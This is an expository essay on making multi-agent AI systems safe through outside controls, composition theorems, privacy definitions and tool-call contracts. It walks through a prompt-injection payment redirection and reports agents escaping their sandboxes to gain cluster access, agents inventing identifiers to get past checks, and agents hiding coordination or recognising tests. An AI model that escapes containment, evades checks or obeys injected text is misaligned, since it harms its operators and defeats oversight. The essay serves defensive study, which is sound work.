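If controls outside the agents limit what each one can do, designers can choose those limits with the whole population in mind. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) argues for building AI systems from many deliberately limited agents instead of relying on ever more capable single models. Each agent would have a clear scope, set by fixed message formats, permissions, and records of where data came from and what the agent did. Engineers could then check each agent against a narrow contract and add checks on the messages between agents.

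One of their examples is an office assistant. No single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication, because a malicious web page could then make it send the data out. Splitting these among three agents isn't enough if they can exchange any message they like. The page can influence the agent that reads it, which can ask the second agent for the data and pass it to the third to send. Spera's remedy of pooling capabilities would flag this group as unsafe. The protection has to come from limits on what the agents can pass to one another.

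Only some of the bounds in the proposal work against an adversary. A permission system still holds after an attacker takes over an agent, but a penalty that only discourages certain actions may not. A bound that relies on an agent being a narrow specialist no longer holds once someone replaces that agent.

Hyland and colleagues accept the objection that a group of agents may behave less predictably than one model, but argue that people can read messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of a large model. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in ordinary messages, which would weaken this reply. Hyland and colleagues answer the objection that useful abilities can also be dangerous by arguing that designers can separate planning from execution and proposals from approvals. They also warn that an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to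 the others, could become as powerful as the single model it was meant to replace. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates and having several check one another. Their position paper does not claim that bounded agents are better for every task.

### A chain in which every handoff is valid

Each agent can stay within its own limits while the agents together serve an outsider. Suppose a manager asks the company's agents to buy goods from an approved supplier, and an outsider has put false bank details on a web page that one of the agents reads.

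| Handoff | Local check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to reading agent | May this agent read web pages about suppliers? | Yes |
| Reading agent to planning agent | Does the report come from a colleague? | Yes |
| Planning agent to paying agent | May the planner request payments? | Yes |
| Paying agent to gateway | Is the agent's total still within 100? | Yes |

The money goes to the outsider, although no agent is adversarial and every check returned the correct result for what it tested. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which information or authority passes from one participant to the next and eventually has an effect outside its original purpose. In their main example of an attack, outside content travels through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. In Miller's terms, the outsider never had permission to use the company's account,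 but the agents gave the outsider authority over it.

A check at the gateway could stop the payment if the request also carried the source of the account number and the purchase the manager approved. The gateway would reject the payment because the number came from a web page. Software outside the agents must record both facts, because an adversarial agent could falsify them. The software that delivers the agents' messages can label everything an agent writes with the sources of everything that agent has read. The manager's system can issue a signed order that names the supplier and the maximum price, and each handoff may narrow the order but never widen it.

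Labels alone would block legitimate payments too, because everything the planning agent writes after reading the page carries the page's label. The company can avoid this by having the gateway take the supplier and maximum price from the signed order and look up the account number in a supplier record that no agent can change. The outsider's page could then affect whether or when the company pays, but could not redirect the money. If a supplier does change banks, an employee would have to confirm the new details and update the record.

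Researchers have begun to build such checks for longer chains. One proposal, Agentic JWT, ties each authorisation to the user's intent and to its workflow. Yang and colleagues still regard it as an open problem to preserve purpose and origin when agents summarise or rephrase one another's messages.

### Five questions to ask of a defence

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking five questions about each. The table gives the answers for the simple spending cap and for the gateway that also uses signed orders and a supplier record.

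| Question | Spending cap | Cap, signed orders and supplier record |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack path must it break? | Overspending | Overspending and payments to outsiders |
| What can it observe? | Who pays and how much | Also the order and the recorded payee |
| What can it change, and when? | It can block a payment before the money leaves | The same |
| What must remain trustworthy? | The gateway and the register of identities | Also the ordering system and the supplier record |
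| What can it repair afterwards? | Nothing | Nothing |

The stronger defence covers more attacks but has more parts that must be trustworthy. Critics object that outside controls only move the problem, because a flaw in the gateway exposes the whole company. Miller acknowledges that a shared platform is a central point of failure for everything that runs on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that agents may attack the controls, so the controls must withstand hostile use.

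Supporters reply that the gateway can be a short, ordinary program with a precise specification, and that engineers can sometimes verify such a program with a machine-checked proof. This reply fails if the gateway is another language model that flags suspicious payments, because such a model has no precise specification and attackers can target it along with the agents it guards.

The reply also assumes that someone owns a platform that everybody trusts. In Miller's example, without such a platform, Cassie can't safely use Max's calculator while he keeps its code secret. Cryptography can still protect messages between their computers, but it can't stop someone from giving away their secret keys, and whoever receives the keys can then act as that person. Outside controls therefore suit ten agents inside one company better than an open swarm whose members run on their owners' machines.

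Another objection is that controls can check actions but not their meaning. The gateway can check that a payment matches a signed order, but not whether the manager signed the order because of a forged invoice. It could block a forbidden purchase that the agents had split into ten innocent-looking parts only if someone had listed that combination in advance. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" are even harder to enforce, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for software that translates such rules into formal policies and shows that the two always agree. It concedes that nobody can check this agreement directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Its more modest reply is that adding explicit rules can only help, because a new restriction never permits anything the old rules blocked if the controls work correctly.

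Agents may also have channels that the controls do not cover. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step of an attack can leave other routes to the same harm open. OpenAI met this problem during internal training and evaluation, with some of its models' safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

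*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows faulty controls, not that containment is impossible. The package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf, and the agents could write to it as well as read from it. The diagnosis is fair, but engineers need to find such channels before the agents do. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file likewise works only if its designer has identified every way to send a message. Miller's guarantees don't cover covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of a program's actions.

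When prevention fails, stopping the attack does not undo its effects. Yang and colleagues note that harmful information may already have spread into agents' memories, documents, login details or newly created agents. Someone has to trace and repair all of these and check that the system is safe again, which researchers have tested much less than prevention. With Miller's caretaker, Alice can likewise cut off Bob's access to Carol, but she cannot make him forget what he has already learned. If an adversarial agent has copied the bank password, the company has to change the password as well as remove the agent.

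## Which kinds of property combine

Supporters of the four views disagree partly because they have different properties in mind. The company's spending limits combine by addition, but secrecy does not, because two agents that each keep a secret on their own can still reveal it once they are connected.

### Quantities that add

If several agents publish statistics about the same customers, each publication reveals a little about every customer. Designers can measure these losses of privacy and add them up, as they can with spending.

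The usual measure is differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. Take a program M that publishes a statistic with some random noise added, and two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].*

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing Ann's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An agent that publishes how many customers bought a medicine can meet this limit by adding noise with an average size of about 10 to the count.

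Suppose twenty agents each publish one statistic with ε = 0.1, and all the recipients collude. Each agent draws its own noise, so the probability of any set of twenty outputs is the product of their individual probabilities. Ann's record changes each probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, and their product by at most (e^0.1)²⁰ = e². The total ε is therefore at most 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. Collusion cannot raise this bound, because the calculation already assumes that somebody sees all twenty outputs.

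A total of 2.0 gives fairly weak protection. Someone who starts out 50% sure that Ann is in the database can become at most 52.5% sure after one release, but 88% sure after twenty. The company therefore needs a single privacy budget for all its agents together, just as it needs a total spending limit.

The theorem holds only if the agents draw their noise independently. Suppose one agent publishes the number of buyers plus some noise, and another publishes the number of buyers other than Ann plus the same noise. Each release satisfies the limit of 0.1, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and shows whether Ann bought the medicine. The sum must also include every release that depends on Ann's data, and each ε must cover all the data about her that the agent uses. If agents choose their questions after seeing earlier answers, each new release must stay within its limit whatever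 those answers were.

Finally, the agents that publish must follow the rules. The theorem holds even if every recipient is adversarial, but a single adversarial publisher with access to the raw records can release them. The company could prevent this by keeping the records behind a gateway that adds the noise itself and tracks the total.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Some secrets need stricter protection. The company may want outsiders to learn nothing at all about its manager's confidential instructions. The classic definition of this requirement is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes it as requiring that commands from people cleared to handle secrets have no effect on what everyone else observes.

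That definition is for systems whose inputs fully determine their behaviour. For systems that can behave in several ways, researchers use generalised noninterference:

*For any two possible runs t₁ and t₂, there is a possible run t₃ with the confidential inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂.*

Whatever outsiders see is then compatible with any confidential instructions the manager might have given.

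McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, began the study of whether such definitions still hold when systems are connected. He found that two systems can each be secure by this definition but insecure when connected. UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) illustrates the problem with two systems that count messages. A simplified version follows.

Agents A and B each handle confidential messages. At some point, each publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each agent can send any number of confidential messages, so the total can be odd or even regardless of how many it has received. An outsider who watches only one agent therefore learns nothing about its confidential inputs.

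Suppose the agents are now connected so that they send all their confidential messages to each other, while A also receives the manager's instructions. After they have exchanged six messages and the manager has sent one instruction, both agents publish at the same moment. A has counted seven messages and publishes "odd", while B has counted six and publishes "even". Their counts would have been equal without the instruction, so an outsider who sees two different words knows that the manager has sent one, even though both agents followed their programs.

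McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, measured the leak in McCullough's example. Two systems process confidential requests, and a system with no request waiting publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time. If each system clears its requests before it has to report, as McLean supposes, each report is a coin toss that reveals nothing. But if the systems are connected in a loop, a confidential request keeps passing between them, so one of them is always busy.

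| Who reports "nothing to cancel" | No confidential request | A request is circulating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program on the confidential side can signal to outsiders by sending or withholding requests. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per use, though the probabilities in the table give 0.16. At the lower rate, two systems that each leak nothing alone could together leak a 128-bit key in about 800 uses.

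### Why the contract rules do not carry over

McLean explains that secrecy requires certain runs to be possible. Outsiders stay uncertain only if the same public events could have happened with different secrets. Connecting two systems removes possible runs, because each system now receives only what the other sends. This cannot break a safety property, since the remaining runs were all acceptable already, but it can break secrecy by removing the run that kept outsiders uncertain. In the counting example, the missing run is one in which the manager sends a single instruction and both agents publish the same word.

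Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. If *T* is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system has an ordinary property *P* when *T ⊆ P*, so each trace can be judged separately. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of traces, and the system has it when *T* ∈ **H**, so *T* has to be judged as a whole. Some hyperproperties don't involve secrets, such as "The average response time over all runs is under one second", where whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

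One example shows why the rule for replacing members fails. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Its replacement always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the replacement was also a possible run of the original, so under the contract rules the replacement guarantees at least as much as the original, even though it reveals the secret every time.

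The rules for connecting members also fail. A contract's guarantee is a set of permitted traces, so it can forbid a trace but cannot require that one be possible. Circular reasoning relies on an induction over the first step at which some member breaks its guarantee, and with a leak of this kind, no single run contains such a step. McLean therefore concludes that Abadi and Lamport's composition principle does not directly apply.

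Clarkson and Schneider define safety hyperproperties, which are easier to handle because they still hold after this kind of replacement. Engineers can verify some of them by comparing a fixed number of runs side by side, using the same step-by-step arguments as for ordinary safety properties. For example, one strict secrecy policy requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to the public continue to look the same. The drawback is that the system's public behaviour can no longer vary at random.

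### Safer connections and stronger definitions

Feedback is the only kind of connection that can break generalised noninterference, as Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved in *How and why feedback composition fails*. McLean showed that the property survives when one system passes its output to another and receives nothing back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are combined without feedback.

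At the company, a reading agent could report to a planning agent, and the planning agent could instruct a paying agent, without creating this kind of leak. But if the paying agent sends even a receipt back to the planning agent, the theorem no longer applies. Language-model agents usually work together by conversation, which is feedback. The UC Davis lecture gives one exception, where feedback is safe if each confidential message arrives only after the next public event.

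The other solution is a stronger definition of secrecy. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, and *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes how it carries over to connected systems. McLean proposed another, separability, and compared several definitions.

| Definition | Main requirement | Survives a one-way chain | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noninterference | Any confidential inputs are compatible with any public events | Yes | Not always |
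| Noninference | Deleting all confidential activity from a run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Any confidential inputs and outputs are compatible with any public events | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictiveness | Earlier confidential activity does not affect the public response to a later input | Yes | Yes |

These definitions have drawbacks. Separability forbids public events from affecting confidential ones, so an agent could not copy public orders into a confidential audit file and send it to the manager. Noninference allows such a file only if the agent writes nothing when there is no confidential input, and McLean notes that it can still let confidential inputs influence public outputs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that the condition enforced by working tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner can fail when two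 programs that satisfy it run in parallel.

All these theorems assume that each system meets its definition. They allow for malicious users, such as the program in McLean's example, but an adversarial member need not meet any definition. If it knows the secret and can reach an outsider, it can send the secret out. The company has to keep the secret from such a member or put a control between the member and every outsider.

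### A definition designed to combine

Cryptographers ran into the same problem with protocols. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder first publishes a commitment, a coded value that hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. One well-known scheme encodes a bid x as *c = g^x × h^r*, where g and h are public and r is random. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals x and r.

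A rival can multiply an honest bidder's commitment by g to get *g^(x+1) × h^r*, a valid commitment to x + 1, without knowing x. When the honest bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and the same r, and wins by one unit. The auction is broken even though the scheme meets both of its requirements, since the honest bid stays hidden until its owner opens it and neither bidder changes a bid.

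A protocol can even be insecure alongside a second copy of itself. In another of Canetti's examples, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret. It then gives the verifier a puzzle that only provers can solve, and reveals the secret if the verifier solves it. The prover also solves one puzzle of the verifier's choice. This is safe in a single run, but if there are two simultaneous runs, a cheating verifier can take the puzzle from one, submit it as its own in the other, and use the prover's solution to obtain the secret.

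Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, set out a definition that rules out such failures. It compares two processes:

- **Ideal process:** all members privately give their inputs to a trusted party, which computes the results and privately returns them. In an auction, it would collect the bids and announce the winner.
- **Real protocol:** the members have no trusted party and exchange messages, while an adversary controls some of them.

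A third program, the environment, represents everything else, including other protocols and other attackers. It chooses the members' inputs, sees their outputs, communicates with the adversary throughout, and then guesses whether it has been watching the real protocol or the ideal process. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary A against the real protocol, there is an adversary S against the ideal process such that no environment can tell the real protocol with A from the ideal process with S with more than a negligible probability. Any damage A can do would then also be possible with a trusted party in charge.

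The commitment scheme fails this test. In the ideal auction, the rival must bid without any information about the honest bid. If the environment picks the honest bid at random and the rival repeatedly beats it by exactly one, the environment can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal auction.

Suppose a larger protocol ρ calls on a trusted party F, and a protocol π securely replaces F in the sense just defined. By the composition theorem, ρ has essentially the same effect with π in place of F. This holds for any number of copies of π running at once, alongside protocols that π's designers have never seen, even if one adversary coordinates attacks on all of them.

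The proof can replace the copies of F with π one at a time, each time treating the rest of the system as the environment. If anyone could notice a replacement, that environment could tell π from F, which the definition rules out. The small probabilities of noticing each replacement add up, so for 1,000 copies the total is at most 1,000 times the largest.

An earlier version of the definition let the environment communicate with the adversary only before and after a run. Canetti showed that this version guarantees security only when protocols run one at a time. The newer definition lets the environment and adversary exchange information throughout the run, so it tests each protocol against feedback from the start.

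Canetti and Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties cannot meet the stronger definition for commitments without outside help. When an adversarial bidder sends a commitment, S must work out the bid from the messages so that it can tell the trusted party. But if S can do that with no special advantage, a dishonest receiver can run the same program on an honest bidder's commitment and learn the bid.

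Protocols can avoid this problem by using a trusted set-up, such as a random string that an honest source publishes for everyone to use. In the comparison, S may generate the string itself and keep a secret key that no real member has, which lets it open commitments. If most members are honest and can identify who sent each message, they can jointly act as the trusted party without such a set-up. *New Notions of Security* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) instead modified the definition so that protocols could combine without a trusted set-up.

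An adversarial member can still do whatever the ideal process allows. A trusted party running an auction would accept a foolish bid, and one counting votes would count a vote to pay a forged invoice. The theorem also covers only what passes through the protocol, so it does not guarantee the secrecy of a bid that a language-model agent mentions in a chat message before the auction.

### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

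*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether language-model agents notice when their separate answers reveal something private when combined. In one example, the first agent knows which name belongs to each customer number, a second knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance records. Together, their answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

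Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind. In each, the questioner had to combine answers from several agents to infer a fact, which was private in some scenarios and harmless in others. Qwen3-32B was always the questioner, while three different models played the agents being questioned. The questioner received a correct plan for what to ask, so the study estimated how much could leak to a questioner that plans correctly.

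In the simplest defence, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data before it answered. In the second, agents also knew which combinations were sensitive, remembered earlier questions, and estimated what the questioner already knew. In the third, a single agent voted several times on each question and refused to answer if any of those votes was a refusal. In the last, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers, and any agent could veto an answer. The first figure in each cell is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner learned nothing about the target, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which it got the full answer.

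| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Shared histories with a veto | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With simple reasoning as the defence, Qwen3-32B revealed at least part of the private fact in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios and gave the full answer in the same share of harmless ones. Gemini's two rates also matched. These agents apparently could not tell from their own part whether a combination was harmful. GPT-5 did much better with the same defence, so stronger models may reduce the problem. All three models date from 2025.

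Patil and colleagues favour the shared defence because it blocked most leaks while refusing fewer harmless requests. The evidence that sharing caused this result is mixed. With Qwen3-32B, repeated votes by one agent scored slightly higher than the shared defence when both kinds of scenario were weighted equally (78.7% against 78.4%), although that agent had no access to the other agents' histories.

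Worst-case membership further weakens the shared defence, because one adversarial agent can veto every answer and can always reveal its own table. Two colluding questioners could also divide the questions between them, so a defence that tracks each questioner separately would miss the combination.

Patil and colleagues argue that privacy guarantees for individual agents do not prevent such leaks. This is consistent with the addition theorem for differential privacy, because training a model with differential privacy protects its training data, whereas these agents looked up private tables while answering. The theorem would apply if each answer were noisy enough to satisfy its own limit. But an exact answer to "What did customer 123 buy?" has no finite ε, and an answer noisy enough to protect that customer would be little use to an agent that has to process the order.

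### Conditions for each kind of property

| Property | What makes it combine | What an adversarial member changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | A limit on each member | Its own limit fails unless something outside it enforces the limit |
| Differential privacy | A limit on each release, with independent noise | As a recipient, nothing; as a publisher with raw data, it can reveal everything |
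| Other safety properties | Contracts with the one-step rule | Guarantees that relied on its contract no longer follow |
| Liveness | An argument that some member always makes progress | It can stay silent or use up what others need |
| Noninterference | No feedback, or a stronger definition | It can reveal any secret it knows |
| Matching an ideal process | Canetti's definition, usually with a trusted set-up | It can do only what the ideal process allows |
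| No forbidden capability | One check of all capabilities pooled together | Nothing, unless it brings a capability that nobody listed |
| Willingness to wait for approval | Utilities that add | It can refuse to wait, but gives honest members no reason to refuse |

To show that a new property does not combine by itself, an engineer needs two members that each have it and a connection under which the pair lacks it. The counting agents example is a reason to look first at connections with feedback. Showing that a property does combine requires proving a theorem that states which connections are allowed. The proof must also let up to f members do anything if it is to cover worst-case membership.

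If a single run can show a violation, and the violation appears at a definite step, contracts are a natural place to start. If the violation shows only when several runs are compared, the engineer needs a definition like restrictiveness or Canetti's, or has to limit how members connect.

Some properties, such as giving ethical business advice, have no definition precise enough to prove such a theorem. Experiments can still show whether a failure depends on interaction. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the relation between the members and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. In the privacy experiment, this could mean giving all the tables to one agent and asking it the same questions. If that agent revealed just as much, splitting the data among several agents would not be the cause. Collusion cannot exist without a relation between members, so an experiment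 on collusion has to keep the relation and vary something else, such as which messages the members can see.

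## What can be proved about a single language-model agent

The rules for combining properties assume that the members already have them. A contract for one of the ten purchasing agents is useless unless somebody can show that the agent keeps it. Engineers can often show this for an ordinary program by reasoning from its code. But a language-model agent's behaviour comes mostly from a neural network whose numerical weights are set by training, and nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

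### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can prove properties of small networks. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified agents controlled by recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Their method takes a trained network, a description of its environment and a requirement written with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The environment may be uncertain, for example because of wind, so the proof has to cover everything the environment might do.

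The method works because each unit in these networks simply adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Several steps of the network and its environment therefore become one large set of linear constraints, and a solver can search for a run that breaks the requirement. This search is exact but slow. A faster method tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity could have.

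In one of their examples, a tiny network reads two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step and updates a value z, which starts at 0. The faster method, which tracks ranges, can show only that z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it cannot prove that z is still at most 2 after the third step. The exact method shows that z is always 0. The update subtracts one hidden unit from another, and since both depend on the same two inputs, the result is never positive. Range tracking misses this because it treats the two units as unrelated. Hosseini and colleagues combine the methods, using the ranges to simplify the constraints before the solver starts.

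A computer can always decide whether an agent meets a requirement about a fixed number of steps, but requirements with no time limit are undecidable in general. Some requirements with no time limit can still be proved using an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, that no step can leave, and in which the requirement holds.

| Task | Network for each agent | Outcome |
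|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole balanced on a cart forever | Two recurrent layers of 16 units | Proved in 5 to 12 seconds |
| Same | One recurrent layer of 32 units | Two of four checks reached the limit of 10,000 seconds |
| Keep a lunar lander's tilt within a limit at the tenth step | Two recurrent layers of 32 units | Settled in 7 to 9 minutes |
| Reach a landmark, with two or four agents | Two recurrent layers of 8 units | Checked for up to nine steps, with time growing almost exponentially |

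The largest of these networks has a few thousand weights, while large language models have many billions. The agents in the last row all follow their trained programs, but the method could in principle cover an adversarial agent by treating its moves as part of the uncertain environment.

Language models also have far more possible inputs than a cart with a pole. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the goal for a model M, a set of input texts D and a requirement R:

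*For every text w in D, M(w) satisfies R.*

If D contains every text up to some length, a verifier that can only send texts to the model and read the replies may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that D needs a structure that lets a verifier handle many texts at once. A purchasing agent that accepted only a form with one of 50 suppliers and a whole-number amount from 1 to 100 would have 5,000 possible inputs, but it could not read an invoice.

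Another idea is to limit how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. The paper argues that such limits become too pessimistic when combined over many layers, and that they prevent the sharp distinctions a useful model has to make. For example, a model must respond differently to "Pay this invoice" and "Don't pay this invoice", even though the two texts are nearly the same.

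*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has a narrower goal. It uses solvers to check claims about single circuits on a declared set of inputs. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and a circuit is a part of a transformer that performs one task. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a simpler symbolic description instead, so the proof applies only to the description. A third method replaces part of the network with a symbolic program. None of these methods verifies a whole language model.

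### Checking each action before it happens

Nobody can prove what a language model will request, so some researchers attach the contract to its requests. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and uses no language model to do so. ContrAgent's contracts have the classical form, but they describe the sequence of tool calls in one session.

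In their example, an agent must get approval before making a refund, and the refund may not exceed $42. The table extends the example to a short session.

| Proposed call | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40, with no approval yet | FAIL | ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent to get approval |
| Request approval | ACTIVE | The call runs and the approval arrives |
| Refund $50 | FAIL | ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves |
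| Refund $42 | ACTIVE | The refund goes through |

FAIL means the call would break the guarantee and no later action could repair it. ContrAgent removes a blocked call from its record, so the session can continue. ACTIVE means nothing has failed for good, though the agent may still have something to do. A third verdict, IDLE, means the assumption has failed for good, so the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee. This could happen if the contract assumes valid authorisation data and the service supplying it sends invalid data.

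Suppose the contract also requires a confirmation after every refund. This is a liveness requirement, so the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent and records FAIL if no confirmation follows. ContrAgent can report this failure but cannot prevent it, as expected from Schneider's theorem.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

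| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, but its weakness did not affect the checker.

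A checker that never makes a mistake can still miss violations that no contract describes. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions from the same benchmark and caught about 75% of them using the contracts. They attribute the misses almost entirely to gaps in the contracts.

In recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 language models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the attacks cut it to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones. Most of the attacks that got through needed no harmful tool call. For instance, some only changed what the agent told the user. In the others, the task allowed every value in the harmful call.

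Blocking bad actions may also leave an agent unable to finish its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. The experiment used two small models, and the survey gives the result its lowest rating for certainty. ContrAgent avoided this outcome on some tasks, perhaps because its messages tell the agent what to do next.

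*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a theorem for a gate of this general kind. With each tool call, the agent submits a proof that the call keeps the contract, and the gate checks the proof. The contract then holds from start to close, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. This follows by induction, because the contract holds at the start and each admitted operation preserves it. The theorem assumes that the models of what each tool does are accurate and that operations run without interruption.

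Like the proof for the payment gateway, the theorem covers an agent that an adversary controls completely. The paper also proves that no safe gate with the same models and information could allow a call that this gate's rule excludes, so an honest agent loses as little freedom as possible. But if the model of the bank's payment service leaves out a fee, the gate may approve a payment that takes the account over its limit.

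### Contracts that hold with some probability

Many requirements concern behaviour that no gate can fully control, such as whether an agent explains its purchases clearly. Under Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework Bhardwaj introduced in 2026, the agent only has to meet such requirements often enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) restates the framework's definition in full.

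Each contract has hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, in sessions that begin as the contract requires:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard constraint throughout the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

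Here p is the required probability, δ is the tolerated shortfall and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Suppose a purchasing agent has one hard constraint, to pay only listed suppliers, and ten soft ones about its records and messages, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3. If it meets only seven soft constraints at step 12, it must meet at least eight again by step 15. The agent must recover in time from every such shortfall in at least 95% of sessions, and at least 95% of sessions must include no payment to an unlisted supplier.

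The company can only estimate whether its agent reaches p. If 59 independent test sessions show no violation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of good sessions is at least 95%. To be equally confident of a rate of at least 99.9%, it needs 2,995 sessions without a violation. The test sessions also have to resemble real ones, and the agent has to behave the same way in both, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

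These estimates, like the failure rates of servers, do not hold against an attacker. If one invoice in 1,000 makes the agent pay a stranger, most short tests will miss it, but an attacker who discovers that invoice can send it every day. The company also cannot simply multiply ten agents' probabilities, since that assumes the agents fail independently.

### Three layers of checks

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single guardrail can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They describe a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

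1. **Before the robot looks around**, the first layer compares its plan with the user's request and the rules. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
2. **Once the robot has sensed its surroundings**, the second layer decides whether it may act there. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. **While the robot moves**, the third layer controls its motion. It limits the force of the arm as the robot hands over a glass of water.

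Each of the three layers has a contract that holds with some probability, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%, however their failures are related. A more informative formula multiplies the probability of the first guarantee, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given both.

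Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It starts from the 97% and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but does not subtract the probability that all three fail together. If all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and never fail separately, the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%, although the system is safe in only 99% of runs. Joint failure is a real possibility when several layers use the same language model, as Bensalem and colleagues note.

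The argument about timing convincingly shows that a system needs checks at three stages, but one program could carry out all three. Bensalem and colleagues answer that such a program would still contain the three layers. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probabilities, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps and a new model requires new measurements. The design covers a single agent. For several agents, they would add a layer that traces each instruction from another agent back to an authorised person, which they consider the most important extension.

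### Proofs about the software around the model

Engineers can prove much more about the ordinary software that carries an agent's messages and runs its tools. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (Furbach, Clorius and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that cooperate without a central controller or a constant network connection. Each machine keeps a log of events, which spread gradually to the others.

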